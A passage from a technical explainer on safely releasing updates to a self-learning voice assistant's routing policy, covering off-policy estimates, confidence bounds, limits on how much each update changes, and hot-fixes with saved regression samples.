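- On the 500,000 where they disagree, the log contains the new policy's choice only about 2,500 times, with a weight of 1/0.005 = 200.
- All the other records have a weight of zero.

The weights add up to a million and their squares to about 100.6 million, so the effective sample size is about 9,900, or 1% of the records. (This assumes that the new policy commits to one alternative on each request. If it spread its choice evenly over all 20 actions, about 19% of the records would count.)

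The Microsoft team calls clipping a temporary fix for this problem. The lasting fix is to explore among plausible alternatives, so that the log contains many records of actions a future policy might choose. The team ranked the candidates by a rough score and gave higher-ranked ones a higher chance of being chosen, which produced much steadier estimates than choosing uniformly at random. Training new policies to stay close to the logging policy also made the effective sample size up to five times larger, with little effect on average reward.

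### Releasing only what clears a lower bound

An estimate alone doesn't justify releasing a new policy, since it may be high by luck. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a *lower confidence bound* on the new policy's value, and the true value has a probability of at most δ of falling below it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, adopts the new policy only if this bound is at least as high as the baseline's value. With δ = 0.05, a policy that is worse than the baseline on average has at most a 5% chance of passing.

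The data used to select a policy can't also provide a reliable test of it, because the highest-scoring of many candidates probably owes some of its score to luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. It can be written as

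lower bound = V̂ − √(2*s*² ln(2/δ) / *n*) − 7*b* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

where *s*² is the variance of the weighted rewards and *b* is the largest value a weighted reward can take. In the example with 20 actions, *b* is 200. If every reward is about 0.9, a million records give a margin of about 0.026. The invented update in the earlier lamp example raised average reward by 0.014, so a real improvement of that size would fail this test.

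The baseline's value is also an estimate, so Jagerman and colleagues release the new policy only when its lower bound reaches the *upper* bound of the policy in use. Because either bound can fail, the guarantee's confidence level at any one moment drops from 1 − δ to 1 − 2δ, which was 90% in their experiments.

The bounds have been very cautious in practice. Thomas and colleagues tested their rule on a grid puzzle, a simulated car on a hill and a model of advertising built from real customer data. Harmful releases never exceeded 0.6%, although the rule allowed 5%. On the car task, the strictest bound produced an improvement from 900 recorded runs, while a version using statistical approximations needed as few as 50.

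Jagerman and colleagues saw no harmful releases, but when they made simulated users click almost at random, their method never released anything on two of three search datasets. A learner without the safeguard improved on both but fell below the baseline on the third, where the cautious method didn't. A simpler version that compared plain estimates instead of bounds was just as safe in every experiment and often learned faster. However, the experiments measured safety by average performance, so they can't show whether dropping the bounds is safe for unusual queries.

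A tighter test bounds the difference between the two policies directly. With the inverse propensity estimator, each record contributes (*w* − 1) × *r* to that difference, a term that is zero wherever the policies give the logged action the same probability. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test. Its method trains a policy that may abstain where several near-optimal policies disagree, leaving those cases to the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the method released a worse policy at most 5% of the time, as designed. With 1,000 or more records, it also found improvements more often than the methods of Thomas and colleagues, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler approach did better.

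*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) extends the same idea to tasks in which each request has a correct label. If the old and new models disagree on at most 0.1% of requests, average accuracy can't fall by more than 0.1 percentage points, and establishing this requires no labels. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The theory doesn't directly cover satisfaction scores, because two identical actions can get different scores.

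*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the lower-bound rule to language models that write several answers and select one. The rule keeps the current behaviour unless a lower bound on the improvement is above zero. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it is not assured for any finite number of records.

### Keeping the old behaviour where records are thin

All these tests accept or reject an update as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead restricts which action probabilities an update can change. Its method counts how often each action appears in the log for each situation. If the count is below a threshold *N*∧, the new policy keeps the old one's probability for that action. The method optimises only over the actions with enough records.

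The researchers prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy is no worse than the baseline by more than a tolerance ζ. A threshold high enough for a small ζ can be enormous, however:

*N*∧ = 8*V*² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 |*X*| |*A*| 2^|*X*| / δ)

Here *V* is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and |*X*| and |*A*| are the numbers of situations and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and γ = 0.95, like the researchers' first test, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each move from each square to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of *V* with 95% confidence. An assistant that makes one choice per request would need far fewer, because its actions don't affect what comes next. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the amount of data these guarantees require "substantial".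 In practice, engineers choose a much lower threshold by experiment and give up the strict guarantee.

Even so, this approach suits the lamp problem better than a test of the average. If the log has few records of "turn off the lamp" going to a music service, the new policy can't start sending it there. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. No proof supports this variant, but it was even safer in their experiments, and it would also prevent the lamp error.

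The method preserves old mistakes along with old successes. If the assistant already gets a rare request wrong, the right action has few records, so the policy may not switch to it. The method also depends on what counts as the same situation. A neural network has to estimate counts from similar requests. If it treats every request beginning with "turn off" as similar, the music service will have plenty of records and the method will allow the change.

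### Why repeated updates use up the guarantee

A 5% risk of a bad release may be acceptable once, but a self-learning assistant takes that risk with every update. If the risk per update is at most δ, the chance of at least one bad release over *k* updates is at most *k*δ. Thomas and colleagues originally gave this bound as 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With weekly updates and δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks and no longer guarantees anything.

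*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the exact chance that at least one bad update gets through in the worst case, where every proposed update is bad and each has the same independent chance η of passing. For *G* updates, that chance is 1 − (1 − η)^*G*. With η = 0.05 and a year of weekly updates, it is 93%. Real updates are mostly better than in this worst case, and a good update can't cause a bad release, but no operator can prove in advance how many will be good.

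Testing every update on the same saved data makes the test less reliable, because later versions adapt to it. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which an updated policy copies the right answers on every stored case and gets everything else wrong. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a milder form in small language models that revised their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on 40 practice problems. When one revision was a real improvement and the rest were noise, 30% to 42% of the changes they kept brought no benefit on new problems.

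ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting test. Its score starts at 1, rises by half each time only the new version gets a problem right, and falls by half each time only the old version does. A change passes if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks the score. In the same experiments, only the real improvement passed. But the 5% limit applies to each change separately, so the risk of accepting at least one useless change grows as more changes are tested.

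Sun and colleagues limit the total risk by giving each update a smaller share of a fixed allowance than the one before. Update *r* gets a share proportional to 1/*r*². These shares have a finite sum, so the total risk stays within the allowance however many updates are made. If the total is 5%, the first update may use about 3% and the fifty-second about 0.001%. A smaller share makes the test stricter, but for the same margin, the fifty-second update needs only about 3.3 times as many records as a single test at 5%.

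The researchers tried this on AI systems that analyse drug studies and product experiments. With validation, the false positive rates stayed below the 5% limit, but without it they reached 9.8% and 18.3%. The researchers could simulate as much fresh test data as they needed, an advantage that an assistant lacks.

Many small losses can also add up without any test failing. If each weekly update is allowed to lower average reward by 0.001, a year of updates could lower it by 0.052. Statisticians who study approvals of medical software call this *bio-creep*. Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version, as well as with last week's, would catch it.

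### What a bound on the average leaves out

If an update introduces a defect in 1 of every 100,000 requests and cuts the reward on those requests from 0.9 to 0, average reward falls by 0.9 / 100,000, or 0.0009 percentage points. Kachuee and colleagues estimated the average reward of one of their policies at 93.37%, give or take 0.02 points. That uncertainty is about 22 times the defect's effect, and shrinking it to the same size would take roughly 500 times as many records. Yet their experiment handled about 40 million requests a week, so the defect would spoil about 400 requests weekly.

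More data wouldn't solve the problem, because the update in the earlier lamp example does raise the average, and a perfect estimate would only confirm that. Balachandran's shortcut shows this most clearly. If the defect is the only change, the two models disagree on 0.001% of requests, so a test of overall accuracy would approve the update without anyone checking those requests.

### Testing each kind of request

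Testing each kind of request separately removes the dilution. If uncertainty grows with the square root of the reduction in data, a segment with 1/100,000 of the traffic has a margin of 0.02 × √100,000, or about 6.3 percentage points. The defect lowers reward in that segment by 90 points, which is far more than the margin.

This calculation assumes that the log covers the new action as well in this segment as elsewhere. But the better the logging policy handled a request, the less often it chose the wrong skill, so the log contains less evidence about that mistake. If the logging policy sends each of these 400 weekly requests to the wrong skill with a probability of 0.005, the log will contain about two records a week of the action the new policy would take, and none in about 13% of weeks.

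Testing many segments can require still more data, depending on how the operator uses the tests. The operator could block an update if any segment shows clear harm. With 1,000 segments and a 5% error rate for each, a harmless update would then set off about 50 false alarms. The standard remedy, a *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each segment needs about 2.9 times as many records for the same margin. Common requests may supply that many, but a small segment will rarely have enough records to show clear harm, so its defects will not block the update.

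The other option is to require evidence of safety in every segment, as Sun and colleagues do. This needs no correction for multiple tests to keep out harmful updates, since an update that harms lamp requests still has to pass the test for lamp requests. But it also makes good updates less likely to pass. If each of 1,000 independent tests passes a good update 95% of the time, almost no good update will pass them all. Sun and colleagues can simulate more data until their tests are reliable enough, but an operator can't make users send more lamp requests.

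*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that pooling the groups into a single test avoids splitting the error allowance, but this is again a test of an average. An operator could give rare requests more weight, but would have to choose the weights.

Segment tests also need someone to define the segments. If engineers search the results for the group with the worst results, they have in effect tested every group they might have picked, and they need fresh records to confirm what they find. Operators can partly avoid this problem by limiting how much an update may change the handling of each kind of request. But few people would think of "turn off the lamp while music is playing" as a category until a user complained, and by then an engineer can save that request and replay it before every release.

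## Live-traffic experiments: limiting how much each update may change

Engineers can limit how much an update changes by comparing the new policy's choices with the old one's, without guessing which requests will go wrong or needing rewards for actions that nobody has tried. Amazon tested such limits on millions of Alexa customers. They mostly worked, but a limit that slows new defects also slows repairs to existing ones.

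### Measuring change

The *replication rate* is how often a new policy acts as the current one does. Kachuee and colleagues calculate it for a request *x* from the probabilities that the two policies give to each action:

*R*(*x*) = 1 − ½ Σₐ |Π(*a* | *x*) − Π₀(*a* | *x*)|

The sum is called the *L1 distance* between the policies. Suppose the old policy gives three skills probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the new one gives them 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The differences are 0.20, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.40, so the replication rate is 80%. The formula halves the sum because any probability taken from one action is added to another, so the sum counts each shift twice.

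Two identical policies score 100% because the formula leaves out the randomness in each policy's choices and measures only what the update changed. If two copies of the old policy each drew a skill at random according to its probabilities, they would match only about 82% of the time (0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02²).

It also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. The result is 80% whether a fifth of the probability moves from a good skill to a bad one or from a bad skill to a good one.

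### One model that copies and one that seeks reward

Kachuee and colleagues built a *hybrid policy* out of two neural networks, a copying model and a reward-seeking model. They trained the copying model to give its highest score to the logged action, and the reward-seeking model to maximise reward, using the inverse propensity weights described earlier. A table holds one number for each intent, which sets how often the policy uses each model.

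To fill in the table, the team runs the reward-seeking model on held-out records and computes its average replication rate, κ, for each intent. If κ meets the target, the reward-seeking model answers every request of that intent. If not, the copying model answers a share *p* of them, chosen at random:

*p* = (target − κ) / (1 − κ)

The formula holds if the copying model replicates the old policy perfectly. The mixture's replication rate is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × κ, and setting this equal to the target and solving for *p* gives the formula. If the reward-seeking model replicates 95% of decisions and the target is 99%, *p* is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. The copying model therefore gets 80% of that intent's requests, and the share of decisions that change falls from 5% to 1%.

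In the invented lamp example, the retrained policy stops the music in response to 1,000 lamp requests a week. Suppose these belong to an intent that receives 20,000 requests a week, and the policy handles the other 19,000 as before. Then κ is 95%, the copying model handles 80% of the intent's requests, and 200 lamp requests go wrong each week. If κ had been computed for the whole home-automation domain, it would have met the target, and all 1,000 would have gone wrong.

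Because the choice is random, the same person can say "turn off the lamp" twice and get two different results. An engineer who replays the request behind a complaint once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The guarantee also depends on how closely the copying model matches the old policy. If it matches 98% of the time, the mixture reaches 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 95% = 97.4%, below 99%.

In normal operation, the reward-seeking model might be retrained daily and the copying model weekly. Since the copying model learns from the hybrid policy's actions, it gradually incorporates the reward-seeking model's changes. Kachuee and colleagues compare this process to a moving average.

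### Four weekly updates on live traffic

The team's main A/B test involved about 6 million customers. The control group used a router similar to the one Park and colleagues trained on users' rephrasings. The treatment group received four hybrid policies, one a week, each with a replication floor of 90% for every intent. Because test slots were scarce, the team didn't retrain the copying model, which imitated the control router throughout. The experiment therefore tested the mixing of the two models but not the moving average. An earlier 49-day trial included two updates of the copying model and seven of the reward-seeking one. It showed steady, statistically significant improvement, although technical problems disrupted the schedule.

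| Offline estimate | First policy | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (%) | 93.37 | 93.41 | 93.88 | 93.75 |
| Replication of the control router (%) | 98.06 | 98.01 | 97.75 | 97.71 |

The policies changed only about 2% of decisions on average, so the 90% floor on the replication rate can have mattered only for the intents that changed most. Live reward was higher than in the control group and generally rose from one policy to the next. The improvements included sending "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to question answering instead of shopping, and "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of question answering. The losses included sending "what is the best song in the world" to a skill that finds music. All three changes lower the replication rate in the same way, whether they help or hurt.

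The correlation of 0.89 between estimated and live reward comes from only these four policies. If each counts as one point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to nearly 1. Meta's chatbot provides better evidence that offline scores can predict live results, although the method was different. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the model's average score for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.95, which with ten points gives an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

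The estimate for the fourth Alexa policy predicted a drop of 0.13 points from the third, clearly more than the margins of error of 0.02 and 0.04. The guard-rails allowed a drop of that size, so the team released the policy anyway, and live reward fell as predicted.

Across about 40 million requests a week, a drop of 0.13 points is equivalent to about 52,000 perfect answers becoming worthless. The harm may have been concentrated in one kind of request, which an average would not show. Keeping the third policy for another week would have avoided the drop. But some tolerance may be reasonable, because a loop that rejects every small decline could get stuck on an old policy while skills and requests change. The fourth policy's estimated reward was also higher than that of the first two.

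### Building the limit into training

The hybrid policy wastes much of the change it is allowed. As Kachuee and Lee point out, its reward-seeking model trains without taking the limit into account. Suppose that the model changes 50 out of every 1,000 decisions, and that 10 of those changes gain 0.50 each while the other 40 gain 0.01 each. With a 99% target, the hybrid policy keeps a random fifth of them, for a total gain of about 1.1. A model that knew it could change only ten decisions could pick the ten best and gain 5. (This works only if the estimated gains are real. If the ten most promising changes are estimation errors, the model will spend its whole allowance on them.)

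Kachuee and Lee therefore put the limit into the training objective. Each domain *k*, such as shopping or music, has a minimum replication rate *m*ₖ and a maximum *M*ₖ. For each logged request, training tries to minimise

−*w* × *r* + exp(*u*ₖ) × max(0, *m*ₖ − *R*(*x*)) + exp(*v*ₖ) × max(0, *R*(*x*) − *M*ₖ)

The first term is the weighted reward with its sign reversed. The second adds a penalty if the new policy replicates too little, and the third if it replicates too much. The numbers *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ set the sizes of these penalties.

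The penalty applies to each request separately. If the new policy always sends a lamp request to the music service, that request's replication rate is close to zero, about 0.99 short of a 99% minimum, even if the domain as a whole averages 99.5%. A rate averaged across a domain or an intent could hide this failure. The penalty doesn't rule out such changes, though, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

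The most detailed list of limits in the experiments was this:

| Domain | Minimum replication | Maximum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Home automation, shopping, notifications | 99% | 100% |
| Music | 90% | 97% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 95% |
| Everything else | 98% | 100% |

A maximum below 100% forces the policy to sometimes choose a different action from the old policy. This supplies the records of alternative actions that off-policy evaluation needs, but some users get worse responses as a result. With a maximum of 95%, the policy should shift at least 5% of the probability to other actions, even on a knowledge question that the old policy already handled perfectly.

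Choosing the penalty weights is the difficult part. If they are too small, the limits have little effect on training, and if they are too large, the reward has little effect. The simplest solution is to use one constant weight for every domain, found by trial and error.

The *minimax* method adjusts the weights during training. One step changes the policy to reduce the total loss, and another changes the weights to increase it. While the policy breaks a limit, raising that limit's weight increases the loss, so the weight keeps rising. Ideally, the policy eventually meets its limits and the weights stop changing. In practice, the results depended strongly on how fast the weights rose, so each list of limits required a new search for good settings.

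The *meta-gradient* method tests the effect of the weights before using them:

1. Make a copy of the policy and train it for one step with the current weights.
2. Measure on a different batch of records how far the copy breaks the limits, counting every domain equally.
3. Calculate how slightly different weights would have changed that result, and adjust the weights accordingly.
4. Train the real policy for one step with the adjusted weights.

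The weights can therefore fall as well as rise. In the run that Kachuee and Lee examined, the weights stayed near zero at first, rose quickly and then fell once the policy broke fewer limits. The same settings worked for all three lists of limits.

### What the limits cost and what they gained

Kachuee and Lee first compared the methods offline on about 40 million logged requests from 27 domains. Each cell below gives the estimated reward and, in brackets, the reduction in violations compared with training without limits. Training without limits had an estimated reward of 89.45%.

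| Limits | Constant weight | Minimax | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% everywhere | 88.95% (64%) | 88.91% (63%) | 88.94% (76%) |
| At least 99% in three critical domains, 98% elsewhere | 88.94% (50%) | 88.93% (38%) | 88.94% (61%) |
| The detailed list, with forced change in music and knowledge | 88.36% (28%) | 88.11% (62%) | 88.41% (78%) |

The meta-gradient method removed the most violations every time. The limits lowered estimated reward by about half a point with the first two lists and by one point with the third, presumably because forcing a policy to change good answers makes some of them worse.

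Limiting change may reduce performance by less than these scores indicate. The unlimited policy was trained on the same kind of estimate later used to score it, so some of its lead could come from exploiting errors in the estimate. A limit on change prevents a policy from moving far into regions where those errors are large.

Kachuee and Lee then tested the hybrid policy and the meta-gradient method on live traffic. Each ran for one week against the production router, with about 3 million customers in each group.

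| Live result | Hybrid policy | Meta-gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward compared with the control group | −0.01% (not significant) | +0.19% (significant) |
| Replication of the control router | 98.13% | 99.11% |
| Violations compared with the hybrid policy | – | 38% fewer |

The meta-gradient policy changed 0.89% of decisions, compared with 1.87% for the hybrid policy, and was the only one to improve satisfaction. This suggests that which decisions an update changes matters more than how many. The hybrid policy missed its 99% target. An imperfect copying model would explain this, though other causes are possible.

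The two methods ran in different weeks, which weakens the comparison. Each had its own control group, which removes the effect of a week that was good or bad for everyone. But customers were not randomly divided between the two methods, and a week with unusual requests might have suited one better than the other. Also, the significant result is for the meta-gradient method against the production router, not against the hybrid policy.

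The live test used the 99% minimum everywhere, so it did not test the detailed list, with its looser rules for knowledge and music. Experts must write such a list by hand, and Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that the domains are an arbitrary way to divide requests. Constrained training also took two to three times as much computing as ordinary training, which is a serious burden for a team that retrains every day.

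### Why old defects get the same protection

Now suppose that the lamp defect is already in the live policy. The assistant stops the music for all 1,000 lamp requests a week, and the reward-seeking model has just learned to turn off the lamp instead. Fixing all 1,000 would change 5% of the intent's 20,000 requests, so κ is again 95%. The copying model again answers 80% of the lamp requests and still stops the music for those 800. The limit therefore blocks 80% of the repair, the same share it would have blocked of a new defect.

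When both models are retrained weekly, the hybrid policy can change how it handles up to 1% of the intent's requests, or 200, each week. The repair therefore takes five weeks, and a new defect of the same size would also take five weeks to take full effect.

A limit on each request is much stricter, because a 99% minimum lets an update shift only one percentage point of probability on any given request. A new defect would affect only about 10 of the 1,000 lamp requests in its first week, but an old one would take about 100 weekly updates to repair. Kachuee and Lee's penalties are softer, so a large enough reward could speed up the repair, but it could also speed up the spread of a new defect that looked rewarding.

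The more often the old policy makes a mistake, the more a repair must change its behavior. If the old policy sends a lamp request to the right skill 40% of the time, correcting it completely gives a replication rate of 40% for that request, and if it does so only 2% of the time, the rate is 2%.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a small grid. An agent has to zigzag from one corner to the other, and the old policy chooses the right move less often as it nears the goal. The researchers trained new policies on a million logged steps. A method that penalises distance from the old policy reproduced the decline. A method that penalises actions the old policy rarely took did well at first, but failed where the old policy had rarely made the right move.

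Their alternative penalises an action only if the old policy's probability of taking it was below a small threshold. Among actions above the threshold, the new policy can choose whichever earns the most reward. With a threshold of 1%, one update could correct a policy that had rightly turned off the lamp only 5% of the time, but it could also make a policy that had wrongly stopped the music 5% of the time do so always.

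There is still a good argument for slow change, because it gives feedback time to correct a bad update. While a new defect spreads over five weeks, the log collects lamp requests that went to the music service, and their low rewards should lead the reward-maximizing model to reverse the change. During a five-week repair, turning off the lamp should earn high rewards, so the repair continues. This works only if the feedback is accurate, and it may not be when users turn off the lamp at the switch without saying anything.

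### How often to move the reference point

This assumes that engineers keep updating the policy they measure change against. If the copying model stays fixed, as it did in the four-week A/B test, the lamp repair reaches only the first 200 requests. The copying model keeps stopping the music for the other 800, however well the reward-seeking model has learned the correct action.

A similar problem appears in training language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that this penalty could come to dominate the training objective, so each update achieved less and less. The researchers dealt with this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent version of the model.

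*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against routinely replacing the reference model. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, each replacement weakens that protection, and a model exploiting flaws in its reward can keep drifting. The paper recommends keeping the original reference and strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier, unless the training method was designed for a moving reference. Both works discuss steps within a training run, but a series of releases involves the same choice.

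The total change that a per-update limit allows depends on how often the model is updated. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that Cursor can replace as often as every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At that pace, a limit of 1% per update would allow about a third of all decisions to change in a week. A second, looser limit measured against a fixed older version would guard against the slow drift described earlier, but it would eventually block large repairs too.

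### Limiting only the harmful changes

The obvious improvement is to protect only the actions that already work. Kachuee and colleagues take a step towards this by reporting the replication rate separately for requests that went well and those that went badly under the old policy. Ideally, the rate would be high for the first group and low for the second. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) applies a similar idea during training. Its method learns a model of past behaviour that gives more weight to actions that turned out well, and keeps the new policy close to that model.

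Researchers who study upgrades of classifiers and language models call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a *negative flip*. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, and limits negative flips by setting the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers the model would lose.

Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, replaced the fixed mixing rate with a gate, a small network that sets the old model's weight for each input. Upgrading a film-review classifier raised its accuracy from 92.0% to 93.1%, but 2.2% of all answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips). The gate cut that to 0.8% and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain. Across three tasks and two kinds of upgrade, it removed 62% of negative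 flips on average. An equal mixture of the two models did almost as well on the film reviews, at 1.1%, so much of the benefit came simply from keeping the old model in use.

Knowing when to fall back on the old model is much harder without correct labels to learn from. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether a large change in a language model's behaviour on a question signals a negative flip. Such changes were fairly often a helpful signal on programming and harder maths problems, but not for every upgrade. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a better guide.

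Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some flips but also discarded correct answers that only the new model gave. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems.

If engineers can check each answer, they can count harmful and helpful changes separately before release. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) does this when a language model revises an agent's instructions and code. Its release test rejected one revision that fixed 42 test cases and broke 28, even though the average score rose. In a separate experiment on web tasks, the full system broke 3.1% of previously working cases. Without the release test, the system broke 14.8% and its final score was only slightly higher (35.0% against 34.2%). The full system also had no "bad releases", compared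 with four without the test, but this is unsurprising because Zhang defines a bad release as one that breaks too many working cases, which is roughly what the test checks for.

Limiting only harmful changes suits defect correction better than limiting all changes, but it requires knowing which old answers were right. A voice assistant has only its reward to indicate this, and the reward may be wrong for the very requests that need correcting. If lamp users who say nothing are counted as satisfied, a system that protects successful behaviour will also protect the defect.

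Narrow corrections use very little of the overall allowance for change. When Ahuja and colleagues retrained Alexa's router on reported defects, it replicated the old policy's decisions 98.31% of the time, the same rate as a router retrained without those reports. But the limit on changes to the defective requests themselves can still block a correction. Once engineers know the right action for "turn off the lamp", they can exempt that request from the limit and keep the limit for everything else.

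## From incident report to release test: hot-fixes and saved examples

Once a user reports that "turn off the lamp" stops the music, engineers know which request fails and what should happen instead. Ahuja and colleagues developed a method for Alexa, which Amazon put into production, in which engineers write a hot-fix so that the policy no longer handles the affected requests. They also save the reported examples and test every later update on them. These examples later help retrain the policy so that it works without the hot-fix.

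### What engineers save from a report

A report typically includes a handful of requests that reproduce the defect. Engineers store each one as a *regression sample*, which is the request and its context together with the wrong action. Users often add examples of what they wanted, and these become *progression samples*, which pair a request with the right action. For the lamp defect, the set might look like this:

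| Saved request, with music playing (invented) | Type | Saved action |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the lamp" | Regression | Music service |
| "Turn off the lamp" | Progression | Home automation |
| "Turn off the jazz" | Progression | Music service |

The jazz request guards against overcorrection. Without it, a policy that sent every "turn off" request to home automation would pass both lamp tests and leave the jazz playing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes the same risk with web search. A team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's tests therefore include questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

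Each of Amazon's samples can also include an identifier, a description of the problem, its severity, the date of the report and a status of active or deprecated. Ahuja and colleagues used about 50 samples from 10 to 15 defects in their experiments. That is very few, but the reward is unreliable on these requests, so a few expert-checked examples may be more useful than thousands of satisfaction scores.

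### How a hot-fix takes over from the policy

An *eligibility function*, *G*(Π, *x*), decides who answers each request. If its value is 1, the policy Π answers. If it is 0, the hand-written rules answer. Ahuja and colleagues treat all these rules together as a second policy, Γ, so the assistant chooses action *a* with probability

- Γ(*a* | *x*) if *G*(Π, *x*) = 0
- Π(*a* | *x*) if *G*(Π, *x*) = 1

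Engineers deliberately make hot-fixes broad because they have only a few examples of the defect and can't list every way users might phrase the request. They would rather divert some requests that the policy handles well than miss some that it gets wrong. As a result, hand-written rules handle part of the traffic and make the logs harder to learn from.

The eligibility function depends on the policy as well as the request, because a hot-fix can depend on the action the policy was about to take. In Alexa's router, an action consists of an interpretation and a skill. Suppose the old policy correctly interprets "turn off the lamp" as a request to turn off a device, but sends it to the music service. Engineers write a hot-fix that sends a request to home automation if it mentions a lamp and the policy interprets it as turning off a device. Because of the condition on the interpretation, the hot-fix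 doesn't redirect requests to buy a lamp or play a song with "lamp" in the title.

After the next update, the assistant interprets the same words as a request to stop playback. The hot-fix's condition no longer holds, so *G* changes from 0 to 1, the policy answers, and the music stops again. Nobody has edited the hot-fix, and the log shows no error. A rule that depended only on the word "lamp" would have kept working, but it would also have sent the song and purchase requests to home automation.

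### Replaying the saved requests

To catch such failures before release, a program runs the new policy on every saved request and records the action to which the policy gives the highest probability. A progression sample passes if that action matches the saved one. A regression sample fails only if the new policy repeats the saved wrong action.

A regression sample can therefore pass while the user still gets a wrong result. If the new policy responds to "turn off the lamp" by turning up the heating, the sample passes because the policy has avoided the old mistake. The sample could also pass if the music stops as before, because the policy may have interpreted the request in a new way that makes this count as a different action. The progression sample would catch both errors. If a user reports only what went wrong, engineers need to work out the right action themselves or settle for a weak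 test.

The program also calculates a *certainty* for each result. If *a* is the saved action, the certainty is Π(*a* | *x*) when the policy's top action matches it and 1 − Π(*a* | *x*) when it doesn't. (The published formula uses the top action's probability in both cases, which looks like a slip. The paper's own example has a failed progression sample with a certainty of 99%, and a top action can't have a probability of only 1% unless there are at least 100 candidates.)

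The last number is the *expected eligibility*, the probability that the policy rather than a hot-fix will answer:

*Q*(*x*) = Σₐ *G*(*a*, *x*) × Π(*a* | *x*)

Here *G*(*a*, *x*) is the value of the eligibility function if the policy picks action *a*. Suppose the updated policy stops playback with probability 0.6 and turns off the lamp with probability 0.4. The hot-fix now applies only when the policy interprets the request as turning off a device, so *Q* is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6.

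Ahuja and colleagues give this example of a finished report:

| Sample | Type | Result | Certainty | Expected eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Regression | Pass | 93% | 99% |
| 101 | Progression | Fail | 99% | 5% |

The policy almost always gets sample 101 wrong, but few users would notice because a hot-fix answers instead 95% of the time. The low eligibility is also a sign that it is too early for operators to remove that hot-fix.

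### When a sample blocks the update

Users see an error only if the policy's action is wrong and the policy is the one that answers. For any two events,

P(fail and eligible) = P(fail) + P(eligible) − P(fail or eligible)

The last probability can't be more than 1, so

P(fail and eligible) ≥ P(fail) + P(eligible) − 1

The guard-rail uses this lower bound as its measure of risk. If the two probabilities add up to 1 or less, the bound is zero or negative and the program skips the sample. Otherwise, it compares the bound with a threshold and blocks the release if the bound is higher. Ahuja and colleagues don't report their threshold.

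For sample 101, the bound is 0.99 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.04. For the lamp request, it is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If failure and eligibility were independent for the lamp request, its risk would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. At worst, every eligible request fails, and the risk is 0.6.

| P(fail) | P(eligible) | Lower bound | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
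| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Samples that passed go through the same check, with P(fail) equal to 1 minus the certainty, because the policy won't always choose its top action. Sample 100 has a 7% chance of failure, which gives a bound of 0.07 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.06. A progression sample could pass with the right action at 45% if two wrong actions had 30% and 25%. With no hot-fix in place, the guard-rail would count the full 55% as risk.

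When the guard-rail blocks an update, operators change the hot-fix until the sample passes. This protects users but can take even more requests away from the policy, so Ahuja and colleagues see it as temporary.

### What the lenient rule lets through

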